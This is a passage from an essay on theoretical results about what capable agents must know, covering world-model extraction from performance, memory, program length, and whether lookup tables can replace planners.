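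In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tests. Suppose the agent must choose between two bets, one that succeeds with probability 0.8 and one with probability 0.2. If it picks the worse bet a fraction $w$ of the time, it loses $0.75w$ of the best possible score, so an agent that loses at most 3% picks the worse bet at most 4% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent can pick the worse bet about three quarters of the time and still lose no more than 3%. We can therefore infer what an agent distinguishes from its performance only where the distinction substantially affects success.

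The same argument applies to memory. Suppose two histories call for opposite bets, and after each one the better bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If both histories leave the agent in the same internal state, it must bet the same way after both, so its average loss over the two is at least 37.5%. To do better, it has to remember something that tells them apart. Nayebi also derives a form of modularity when the tests fall into separate blocks. This is closer to a result about structure, but it concerns which situations the agent's memory must distinguish, and a table with a row for each history distinguishes them all.

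### What a capable policy implies about length

The extraction theorem's method for recovering the model is a fixed, fairly short program. Combined with the agent program, it gives a description of the world's transition probabilities, within the theorem's margin of error. An agent program that is capable from its first step therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of those probabilities at that accuracy.

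*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that in a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions, an optimal policy for one reward function contains $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the world. That is about 46 bits for 20 states and five actions, and a million bits for a million states and two actions. The formula gives an average over possible worlds, so a world with simple rules may require much less.

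A program shorter than this can still become capable by learning a model of the world and keeping it in working memory. The extraction theorem then applies to the policy the program has after learning.

Broad competence and a length cap together rule out the giant table. A table that handled every goal up to some depth would need entries for a doubly exponential number of goals, whereas a program that stores the transition probabilities and a general planning method hardly grows as the goals get deeper. But Richens and colleagues' proof needs only about $n$ goals for each transition, and a table could store the answers to those. Even when the full range of goals rules out a table, a separate model and planner are only the most obvious way to compress it. None of these theorems shows that every other way exceeds the cap, and the tangled planner suggests that some fit within it.
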